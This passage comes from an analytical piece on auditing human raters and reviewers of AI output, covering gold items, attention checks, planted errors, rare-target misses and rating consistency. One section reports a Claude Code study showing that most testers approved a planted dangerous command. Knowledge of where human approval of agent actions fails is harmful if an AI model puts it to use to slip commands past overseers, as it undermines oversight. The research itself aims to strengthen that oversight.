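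The larger gap for real gold items may partly reflect skill. A rater who misunderstands "safer" will tend to miss both the gold items and the ordinary ones for the same reason. The instructed checks don't require judgement about safety, so they can't detect this kind of error. Because gold items can detect it, they are more useful to a company that only wants accurate labels, but the gap is a poor measure of diligence.

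The added sentence could also conflict with the task. In one item, the user wanted to make an ex feel bad on social media. The first response advised against it, the second explained how to do it, and the check required raters to select the second. A rater who read everything and followed the instruction to choose the safer answer would have failed the check.

The ordinary items were meant to be easy, so the experiment can't show whether passing the planted questions predicts care on close comparisons. The researchers kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%, so that they could treat the recorded label as correct. Some pairs still look debatable. In one, the user asks how to shame a political opponent over past misdeeds, and both answers offer advice on how to do it.

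Everyone also knew about the test. The task description said that a bonus, worth half the base pay, depended on a check that looked similar to the other questions. This probably made both groups more careful than raters who don't expect a test. There was no group without planted items, so the experiment can't show how much the warning changed behaviour. Some platforms also tell their raters about the tests, so the set-up isn't unrealistic. Appen's *Complete tasks in the UHRS platform* tells raters that blind test questions measure their accuracy.

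### Whether a good start predicts good work later

Gold items take up paid time, so a company would like to test new raters heavily and trusted ones lightly. This works only if people who start out careful stay careful. Hata, Krishna and colleagues studied three large image-labelling projects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work, in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016). Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy changed by only about one percentage point from the start to the end of their time on a project. For example, it fell from 88.4% to 87.5% for those who wrote questions and answers about pictures. Workers who did quick yes-or-no verifications became about a quarter faster without losing accuracy.

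The researchers then tested whether workers aim for the minimum that gets them paid. A total of 1,134 workers judged whether short descriptions matched parts of images. Each task contained 58 such judgements, including three gold items (which the paper calls attention checks). The false gold items were very obviously wrong. For example, one applied the description "a very tall sailboat" to a picture of a woman in a white dress. To stop workers from memorising the answers, the researchers made 11,290 different gold items, so each appeared about three times on average.

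The software calculated each worker's accuracy on the last 30 gold items. If this accuracy was below the pass mark, the task was rejected unless the worker had got all of the task's three gold items right. The pass mark was 96% for some workers and 70% for others. In each group, only some workers could see their score and the pass mark.

Average accuracy was between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Workers with the low pass mark did not slack off, even when they could see how far above it they were. The high mark did affect who stayed, since 200 of the 267 workers who had to reach 96% and could see their score quit after falling below it.

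Many of them may have been unlucky. The 96% mark allows one mistake in 30, and someone who is right 95% of the time makes two or more mistakes in 30 items about 45% of the time. The 70% mark allows eight mistakes, so a worker who guesses on half the items and gets the rest right will meet it about two thirds of the time. A company that wants to catch this kind of guessing without losing good raters needs more than 30 gold items per decision.

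Hata and colleagues also found that workers' early accuracy predicted their later accuracy well. For workers with at least 200 tasks in the question-writing project, they used average accuracy on the first five tasks to predict accuracy on the last tenth. The predictions were off by 3.4 points on average, compared with 6.9 points when they guessed the group average for every worker.

This supports heavy testing at the start, but mostly for simple work. The verifications took a few seconds each, whereas comparing two long chatbot answers can take several minutes. The analysis also leaves out people who gave up early. Accuracy did not reveal every kind of low effort. About 7% of the long-term workers who described images increasingly used stock phrases that fit almost any picture, and other workers voted these descriptions correct because they were true.

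### How raters recognise and share gold items

Many raters see the same gold item, while an ordinary item may go to only one or a few of them. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) that workers who cooperate can use the limited size of the gold set to work out which items are tests. Their 2020 follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, found that shuffling the gold items or generating them automatically did not prevent this.

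The follow-up also found that workers who knew which items were probably gold spent more time on those without neglecting the others, so the overall quality of their work went up. Counting on this with preference labels would be risky, because raters who seek out such information to save time have a strong reason to click through everything else, and they would still have an excellent gold score. If a rater spends much longer on gold items than on ordinary items of similar length and difficulty, the auditor should suspect that the rater can tell them apart.

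A bigger pool makes sharing less useful, but one as large as Hata and colleagues used would be expensive for preference data. If an expert needed two minutes to confirm each item on a reward model's shortlist, 11,290 items would take about 376 hours. A smaller pool can work if the company retires items after a limited number of uses. Appen also lets job owners hide the answers so that raters never find out which questions were tests, but it points out that raters then don't learn from their mistakes.

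### Visible gold

With visible gold, raters learn after answering that the item was a test, and they see the correct answer. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried this with Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around the faces in photographs. The photographs had one to 14 faces, and box quality fell as the number of faces rose. The researchers scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and gave a missed face a score of zero.

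| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No gold items | 73.7 |
| Visible gold at regular intervals | 75.5 |
| Visible gold at the start only | 75.5 |
| Frequent at first, then occasional | 75.7 |
| Regular intervals, with a bonus instead of a warning | 74.7 |
| Frequent at first, with running score, bonus tiers and blocking | 79.3 |

Feedback with a warning improved results by only about two points, but the other methods the researchers tried, such as paying by the number of faces or splitting up the photographs, did no better than the ordinary task, and most did worse. The last version produced the large improvement. It showed workers their running score, gave them another gold item straight after a poor result, and blocked anyone who failed three in a row and had a low average.

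That version combines teaching, motivation and the removal of poor workers, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also had no version with hidden gold items, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the feedback and how much from knowing that tests are coming. The workers had already qualified for this type of work, which probably left fewer careless people to improve or remove.

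The face-drawing task qualifies the finding by Hata and colleagues that workers stay consistent. Quality fell as people completed more photographs if there was no gold or if the gold stopped after the start, but held steady when gold items kept appearing. Drawing up to 14 boxes takes far more effort than a yes-or-no verification and is closer in effort to reading two long answers. A company should therefore be cautious about ending the tests once a rater has started well. The version with frequent gold at first is a compromise. After 100 photographs, 11% of a worker's items had been gold, compared with 20% when gold appeared at regular intervals.

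Visible gold is harder to justify for preference labels than for tasks with a correct answer, such as drawing a box around a face, because feedback on a preference teaches raters what the company likes. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that the examples chosen for feedback can bias the people who see them. If most gold items favour short answers, the feedback may train raters to pick short answers as a shortcut. The risk is smaller when the project has a written standard, such as whether an answer contains a factual error. Raters who know which items are gold can also warn each other about them more easily.

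### What failing an attention check means

Most of the evidence on attention checks comes from surveys. According to *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*, earlier studies have consistently found that people who fail an instructed item are more likely to show other signs of poor responding, such as rushing. In *Does Stigmatized Social Risk Lead to Denialism?*, a survey about health risks, 259 of 1,946 respondents missed an item that told them to select "not likely". Respondents who failed the survey's checks also tended to give the same answer to question after question.

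These are differences between groups, and a single failure is weak evidence about one person. In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021) gave three kinds of check to 564 of the platform's top-rated workers, who were paid more than $22 an hour. The first was a pair of statements with obvious answers, the second asked people about their own attention, and the third was a minimum completion time. At least one check was failed by 126 people, but only six failed all three. If the checks all measured the same carelessness, the groups who failed each one would have overlapped more.

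Most failures were on the question about attention. To pass it, respondents had to "strongly agree" both that they had paid enough attention and that their effort made their answers worth using. This rule would have failed careful people who only agreed and passed careless people who strongly agreed.

How many people fail a check can depend as much on its wording as on who takes it. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a study of different groups of Mechanical Turk workers, about a fifth of each group missed at least one of four checks, but between 96% and 99% passed the most clearly worded one. Morning Consult, a polling company, tried a check in which it told people to select one item from a list, then to ignore that instruction and select two particular items. More than half failed, and many of them had selected one of the two correct items.

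Other people fail because they think about the question. Researchers expect everyone to disagree with "All my friends are aliens", but *Data quality in online human-subjects research* reports that one participant reasoned that we are all aliens if there is other life in the universe. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* describes a study by Curran and Hauser in which some people read such items aloud and still gave an answer the researchers counted as wrong.

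Some respondents also understand the instruction and refuse to follow it. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, found that 61% of the people who failed their check seemed to have done so deliberately. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying. More people passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check, which takes almost no effort. Paid raters have more to lose than survey respondents, so they probably refuse less often, but a company that dismisses people over a single failed check will still lose some who were reading carefully.

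It is less clear whether attention checks change how people do the rest of the work. *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?* (Kung, Kwok and Brown, 2018) found no effect on answers to a management questionnaire in two studies with 816 people. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* cites other work that found checks change the experience of taking a survey. Both could be true, since people can feel watched and still give the same answers.

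For preference labels, attention checks are most useful for catching people who click without looking at the page. They are much less useful for detecting whether someone reads the outputs, and language models can pass them.

### Easy gold items and close comparisons

Gold items have to be clear, or careful raters with unusual taste would fail them. A gold score therefore measures how well someone handles easy comparisons, while much of a rater's ordinary work may consist of close ones. *How Many Workers to Ask?* found that good workers on a crowdsourcing platform did significantly better than poor workers on relatively hard tasks, but the two groups differed very little on easy ones. The gap on hard tasks could reflect skill as well as care, but the results suggest that easy items are a poor way to rank people.

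A rater who clicks at random only on the close pairs will therefore get nearly every gold item right, and choosing the very clearest gold items can make the problem worse. In the model in which a less committed rater is noisier on every item, the commitment parameter θ multiplies the reward margin. Consider a fully committed rater (θ = 1) and one with θ = 0.5:

| Reward margin | Right answers, θ = 1 | Right answers, θ = 0.5 | Difference |
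|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 99% | 1 point |
| 2.2 | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| 0.4 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

On gold items like the two in the Prolific experiment, the less committed rater is almost indistinguishable from the fully committed one. Moderately clear items separate them much better. The most certain pairs are therefore the right gold items for catching raters who flip coins, but not for catching raters who skimp in this way. An auditor who doesn't know how raters skimp should include both kinds of item.

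Moderately clear items need different scoring. Even a fully committed rater gets about one in ten wrong, so the auditor has to count misses over many items rather than treat a single miss as a fault. The auditor also shouldn't rely on a reward model to select these items, because the model's 90% prediction is only an estimate of how many careful people would agree. It is safer to give candidate pairs to a panel of trusted raters and keep the pairs on which about nine in ten choose the same answer.

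## Planted errors in review work where most outputs are fine

A rater who compares two answers without reading them will often choose the worse one. Many people who oversee AI systems instead review one output at a time and approve, correct or reject it. For example, a programmer may have to approve each command before an AI coding assistant runs it. Most outputs in this kind of work are acceptable, so a reviewer who approves everything without checking is nearly always right.

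Suppose 2% of outputs are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is 98% accurate. Another reviewer reads every output, catches 70% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones. This reviewer is 96.5% accurate (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.97), and so looks slightly worse.

Agreement rates are just as misleading. Two careful reviewers with these error rates, erring independently, agree with each other on 93.5% of outputs, while each agrees with the person who reads nothing on 95.7%. Repeated items don't expose that person either, just as they don't expose a rater who always picks the longer answer.

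The auditor needs to know what share of faulty outputs the reviewer approves. Ordinary work contains few faulty outputs, and the auditor would have to find them first, so it is easier to plant some. Five are enough to expose someone who approves everything, since a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would miss all five only about once in 400 tries. The auditor needs about 40 planted errors to tell a reviewer who catches 70% from one who catches half, by the sample-size formula and error rates used for expert checks. If one output in 100 is planted, the reviewer would have to review 4,000 outputs to see all 40.

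### Careful people also miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied rare errors with search tasks, in which people look for a target among other objects. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched images somewhat like baggage X-rays. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the test with 20 young adults who looked for a tool among up to 18 objects.

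For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session.

| Study | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% | 30% (1% of images) |
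| Fleck and Mitroff | 10% | 31% (2% of images) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, with a key to correct the last answer | 4% | 10% (2% of images) |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% | 30% (about 1% of images) |

The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic. The clinic's 30% miss rate is based on 50 cancers, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. But all six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so radiologists could see those seven on the scans. If experts miss this many when reading what they believe are real patients' scans, a reviewer who misses a planted error may still have checked the output.

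Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting a target. The size of this increase is probably somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger increases.

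A reviewer might miss 16% of faulty outputs and wrongly reject 16% of good ones. If this reviewer becomes more reluctant to reject outputs but is just as able to spot faults, then under the standard bell-curve model, misses could rise to 31% while wrong rejections fall to 7%. If 2% of outputs are faulty, overall accuracy would rise from 84% to 93%. A company that pays for accuracy would then reward the reviewer even though they miss almost twice as many faulty outputs as before.

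An auditor should therefore compare how often a reviewer rejects planted errors with how often they reject ordinary outputs. A reviewer who rejects one output in 20 at random will reject about 5% of the planted errors. One who rejects 40% of the planted errors and 1% of everything else is reading the outputs, but wants a lot of evidence before rejecting one.

Some misses are slips of the finger. When Fleck and Mitroff gave half of their volunteers a key to correct their previous answer, the effect of rarity on misses largely disappeared. The volunteers had often noticed the tool they were looking for just after pressing "absent" out of habit. An undo button would be an easy way to help reviewers who click "approve" out of habit, though it may not help much with long outputs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites evidence that a chance to correct answers does not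 remove the effect in harder searches.

The frequency of each kind of error matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reliably catches formatting mistakes could still miss an invented quotation that turns up once in a thousand outputs, and an auditor who plants only common mistakes won't discover this.

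### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports already plant fake threats in screeners' everyday work. With threat image projection, software merges a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who flags the item learns at once that it was fictional. The software records each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional threats found. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

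At the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners' average hit rate on fictional threats was 88%. That rate measures how well they find real threats only if the fictional ones resemble them. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the fictional threat images. About a third had a visible flaw, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of those of bags. The screeners had just had an hour of instruction on such flaws, so they may notice fewer during normal work. Still, a screener who learns to look for badly placed pictures will have a good hit rate that doesn't reflect skill at finding real threats. Planted errors in AI outputs, like gold items, therefore have to resemble the ordinary work.

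Hit rates also depend on which images a screener gets. Riz à Porta and colleagues measured the difficulty of each fictional item by the share of times screeners at the airport had missed it over a year. An auditor could measure the difficulty of planted errors in the same way, to avoid penalising a reviewer who got the hard ones.

### Planting makes errors less rare

Planting errors makes errors more common, which changes the conditions the auditor wants to test. If 2 of every 100 outputs are faulty and the auditor adds two more faulty ones, the rate nearly doubles, to 3.9%. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancer cases from about 0.3% to 1%, which they thought was too small a change to matter.

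Larger changes in how often targets appear do matter. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search images for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary images. Adding 50 images that all had a T raised the overall share to 25%, and the students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images.

When students looked for both T and O and the researchers planted only one of them, students did not get better at finding the other. In another version, four fifths of the planted images had one letter and one fifth had the other. Students found the more frequently planted letter 79% of the time it appeared, up from 70.5% without planting. For the other letter, the rise from 67% to 70% could have been due to chance. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting mainly changes how common people think a particular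 target is.

Planted errors make reviewers better at finding similar real ones, which a company may welcome. But the score on planted errors will then overstate how many errors reviewers would catch without the planting, and it may be a poor measure of how well they catch other kinds. Planting a few errors of many kinds reduces both problems, but the auditor then needs longer to collect enough evidence about each reviewer.

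Heavy planting can also increase false alarms. In an experiment with simulated tumours, Chen and Howe tested a method that raised the frequency of targets from 4% to 44%, and compared it with having two people read every image. With the method, people found more tumours but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling tumours from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic.

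Feedback can help or hurt, depending on when people get it. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image was associated with a larger effect of rarity, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback only on planted errors, which reminds people that errors do occur.

### Dangerous commands in a coding assistant

Anthropic ran a large test of this kind on people supervising Claude Code, its AI coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. For the study, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did no damage.

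Only 143 testers (13.6%, plus or minus about two percentage points) rejected the dangerous command. Testers who saw it early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Some testers may have lacked the skill to recognise the danger. But skill shouldn't decline during a session, so the drop to 5% suggests fading attention or a growing habit of approving. The comparison is between different people, though, so if the late group included more testers who rushed through their requests, some of the difference would have existed from the start.

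The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even so, 13.6% is so low that people probably weren't checking most commands. The test is much weaker evidence about any one tester, because each saw only one planted command.

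### What an approval rate can show

In ordinary use, according to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. The company suggests that many of them click through by reflex. The planted commands make this plausible, but the approval rate alone does not. If a share f of requests deserves rejection, and the user rejects a share h of those and a share a of the harmless ones, then

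rejection rate = f·h + (1 − f)·a

A perfect reviewer (h = 1, a = 0) rejects 3% of requests if 3% are bad. If 10% are bad, a reviewer who catches 30% of them and never rejects a harmless one also rejects 3%. So does someone who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random. To tell these reviewers apart, an auditor has to know which requests were bad, and planting bad requests gives the auditor some known cases.

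Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, which shows that many of them read plans before approving them. A lower rejection rate for commands wouldn't show that users neglect them, because a plan gives users much more to disagree with. Users may also reject a plan that has no mistakes because they want a different approach.

People can also choose not to review each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Some may check the finished code instead. About half of active command-line users had also written rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval. The 97% leaves out commands that users had allowed in advance, so it doesn't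 measure how much of the agent's work anyone checked.

### Reviewing a model's suggested labels

When a language model suggests a label and a rater only has to confirm or change it, the rater may follow the model without checking. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of such suggestions with 350 raters and 7,000 labels. In the main task, raters assigned themes such as "not wanting to get the virus" to 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19. Some raters saw no suggestions, while others saw themes chosen by GPT-4, either listed below the quote or already highlighted in the form. Five raters worked on each quote in each version.

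| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five raters also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five raters also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The suggestions did not save time. Raters who saw them spent extra seconds, possibly because Schroeder and colleagues also asked them to judge how helpful the suggestions were. These raters also reported more confidence in their answers, and their labels changed a great deal. Without suggestions, a majority of raters applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four quotes. When GPT-4's themes appeared as text, a majority applied it to 19.

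A rater who accepts a suggested theme may have read the quote and found the theme reasonable, especially when 20 themes overlap and several could fit. Accepting the suggestion without reading the quote would leave the same label. The check questions in the experiment couldn't distinguish these cases well. Raters failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who did not. But the researchers had chosen questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so a rater could pass them and still defer to the model on every debatable quote.

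An auditor could learn more by planting wrong suggestions, such as a theme about employers on a quote that mentions only family. A rater who reads the quote should remove the theme, while one who accepts everything will leave it in. The auditor could also withhold suggestions on a random share of items to measure how much suggestions change the labels. Schroeder and colleagues included groups without suggestions but did not plant wrong ones, so their experiment shows that suggestions had a strong influence, but not how much of it came from raters who didn't check.

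Suggestions also undermine agreement as evidence of careful work. Five raters who see the same suggestion can agree because they all followed it. If a developer uses their labels to test the model that made the suggestions, the model will look better than it is. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from raters who worked without suggestions and 0.79 against labels from raters who saw its suggestions as text.

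## Asking again and swapping answers: tests of the rater's own judgement

Planted items only work where the auditor knows the right answer. On questions of taste, an auditor can instead test whether raters stick to their own earlier judgements. The auditor can show raters the same item twice and see whether they rate it the same way, or show them the answer they rejected, tell them they chose it, and see whether they object. A rater who fails either test may have been careless, but may also have read everything and had no firm opinion.

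### Answers without opinions

People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this finding to Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically.

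A constructed preference is a judgement someone forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. People may choose A over B and then give B the higher score, or react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality". A rater who would choose the same answer on three days out of four has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on it. They see much less value in non-attitudes.

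Neither requires carelessness, but on repeated items an unsettled opinion (a high δ) lowers the match rate just as carelessness does.

### Similar items with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to chatbots and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people how harmful each of 150 prompts was, on a scale from 0, marked by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, marked by a question about trafficking children.

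Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Pairs compared | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 20% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 36% |

Both counts include pairs that deserved different scores. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but the answers were identical in only 65 of those and different in the other 70.

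The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of similar prompts, not from raters scoring the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of the pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they expected raters to find one prompt more harmful. For example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asked the same about teenagers. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the rater gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score, as the researchers expected. A stricter count in the same paper includes only gaps of more than 30 points on equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction. That leaves 78 cases, or 12% of the comparisons.

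The PRISM figure is also uncertain because the software may have paired different answers to the same question. In the paper's robustness check, 43,933 pairs in PRISM meet the same similarity cut-off, and the scores in 55% of them differ by at least 15 points. This share barely changes whether the software accepts loosely similar prompts or requires an exact match, probably because PRISM raters saw up to four models' answers to each opening prompt. If the software matched only the prompts, most of these pairs would be different answers, which a careful rater would often score differently.

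### The 44 exact repeats

The best evidence of self-contradiction in PRISM comes from 44 pairs of scores that the same rater gave to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. In the most extreme example, a user wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The user scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Three scores make three pairs, so this exchange probably accounts for three of the 44.

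Ghafouri and colleagues used their judgement to classify the cases. They considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether sensible criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the exchange.

| Classification | Example | Cases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The "Hello" exchange | 25 | 36.5 points |
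| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | 33.1 points |
| Measurement artefact | An answer that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | 31.0 points |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | An answer that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | 22.0 points |

They reasoned that people have no preferences about a greeting but could find a neutral answer about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next. A score of 47 for an answer that only repeats the prompt suggests that the rater misunderstood the task or didn't read the answer.

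These classes describe the items better than the raters. Someone who moved the slider at random would be classed as having a non-attitude about the greeting, a constructed preference about Kanye West and a measurement artefact on the repeated prompt. The average gaps in the first three classes are also similar, so the scores barely distinguish them. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classed as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or task-based content were. Ghafouri and colleagues used the content to assign the classes, so this pattern is only weak support for their scheme, although they cite it as support. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

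The 44 cases also can't show how often raters contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps between scores. Estimating the rate would require the number of exact repeats that received close scores.

Some of the repeats may not have been separate occasions. From the second turn of a PRISM conversation, raters scored two answers from the same model together, so if the model produced the same text twice, the rater saw two copies at once. This probably happened in a conversation about slavery, where the model agreed to change the topic and the rater scored its reply 90 and 59, because such a specific exchange is unlikely to have occurred twice. A rater who saw two identical answers might have scored one and ignored the other. Four of the nine examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which would fit an untouched slider if it started in the middle.

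### Inconsistent raters and harm judgements

Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping the less consistent raters reverses the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line between harmless and harmful. According to the appendix, the majority's judgement changed on 17 prompts when they kept only the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they kept only the less consistent half.

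Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%, but the headline figure is 18.6%. Adding the 11 other changes gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so that figure may combine both comparisons. The figure could also be correct as described if the analysis covered only about 91 prompts.

The less consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined judgement more permissive, so adding more raters would not remove the error.

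However, this analysis measured how consistently people rated prompts on the same theme, not whether they contradicted themselves on repeated items. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm, and divided the variation in each rater's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

A careful rater can easily have a high ratio, because Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to harmful. Suppose five prompts about child safety are increasingly harmful. One rater scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, while another gives all five 95. The second rater looks more consistent and has a higher average, but may have paid less attention to the differences. This could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm scores.

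The majority is also easier to reverse in this dataset than in most. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of their 11 harm levels, where a small shift in the scores can change the result.

### Inattention or unsettled opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues say that scores remain inconsistent even among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items. They add that the inconsistency depends on wording and content, which they would not expect if raters were simply disengaged. Both points count against the simplest explanation, that raters weren't paying attention. If that were the cause, clearer tasks and better screening should remove most of the problem.

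The first part of the reply is weak because they give no separate figures for the raters who passed, and passing an attention check doesn't show that someone read the other items. A link with content doesn't rule out carelessness either, since people may take less care over a greeting than over a question about politics.

The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms provide a better test. On two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. This rose to 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24% for two requests to manipulate a nuclear reactor. Two random scores between 0 and 100 differ by more than 30 points 49% of the time. If about 10% of the raters had scored everything at random, they would account for all of the large gaps on the Goldman Sachs pair, but only about five percentage points of the 22% and 24% on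 the other two pairs.

The average scores for the two reactor prompts were 80 and 65. Random scoring would not favour one prompt over the other, so many raters must have noticed the wording and reacted to it, though some may have been careless only on the technical prompts. The difference supports Ghafouri and colleagues' view that inattention isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't prove that the raters lacked settled opinions, because the two prompts, which one researcher classed as equivalent, may not be. The prompt with the higher average was an instruction to ignore alarms, while the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown.

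A 100-point slider also produces inconsistency on its own. If a careful rater with a stable opinion varies in where they place the slider, with a standard deviation of just over eight points, two of their scores for the same answer will differ by at least 15 points about 20% of the time, which matches the main PRISM result. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider is demanding and adds noise to each person's ratings. The score may also depend on the other answers on the screen, since a plain greeting looks better beside three bad replies than beside three good ones.

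Slider noise can't explain scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting. Either inattention or the lack of a real preference could explain them, and the scores alone don't show which. Inattention is more likely for the answers that only repeated the prompt, because anyone who read them should have seen that they were useless.

### Repeating a choice between two answers

Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids most of the noise in slider ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal information, ten people compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions. Three days later, they judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

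| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Under the formula for repeats, fully careful raters would match 68% of the time if δ were 0.64. If δ were 0.2, the same result would mean raters skipped more than half of the items. The first explanation seems more plausible, since people have some reason to care about answers to their own questions. The scale also had an "about the same" option, and switching to it counted as a mismatch, so a forced choice would probably have produced more matches. People were more consistent about strong preferences, as you would expect if they wavered on close calls, but the sample was small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

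Other judgements are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in the opposite order, no score changed by more than one point. This is a generous standard, because two random scores would be that close 52% of the time. Similarity is also probably easier to judge consistently than preference.

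Reversing the order of the answers is still a useful addition to a test with repeated comparisons, because it exposes a rater who always picks the answer on the left, though not one who always picks the longer answer.

People's general views about AI also seem more stable than their judgements of particular answers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and showed them their own descriptions of how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. Participants also talked to four models at a time, then ranked them and scored them from 0 to 100. They ranked their highest-scored model first only 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, even though they made both judgements in the same session. This fits the idea of constructed preferences, in which people with stable values still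 judge a particular conversation differently depending on how they are asked.

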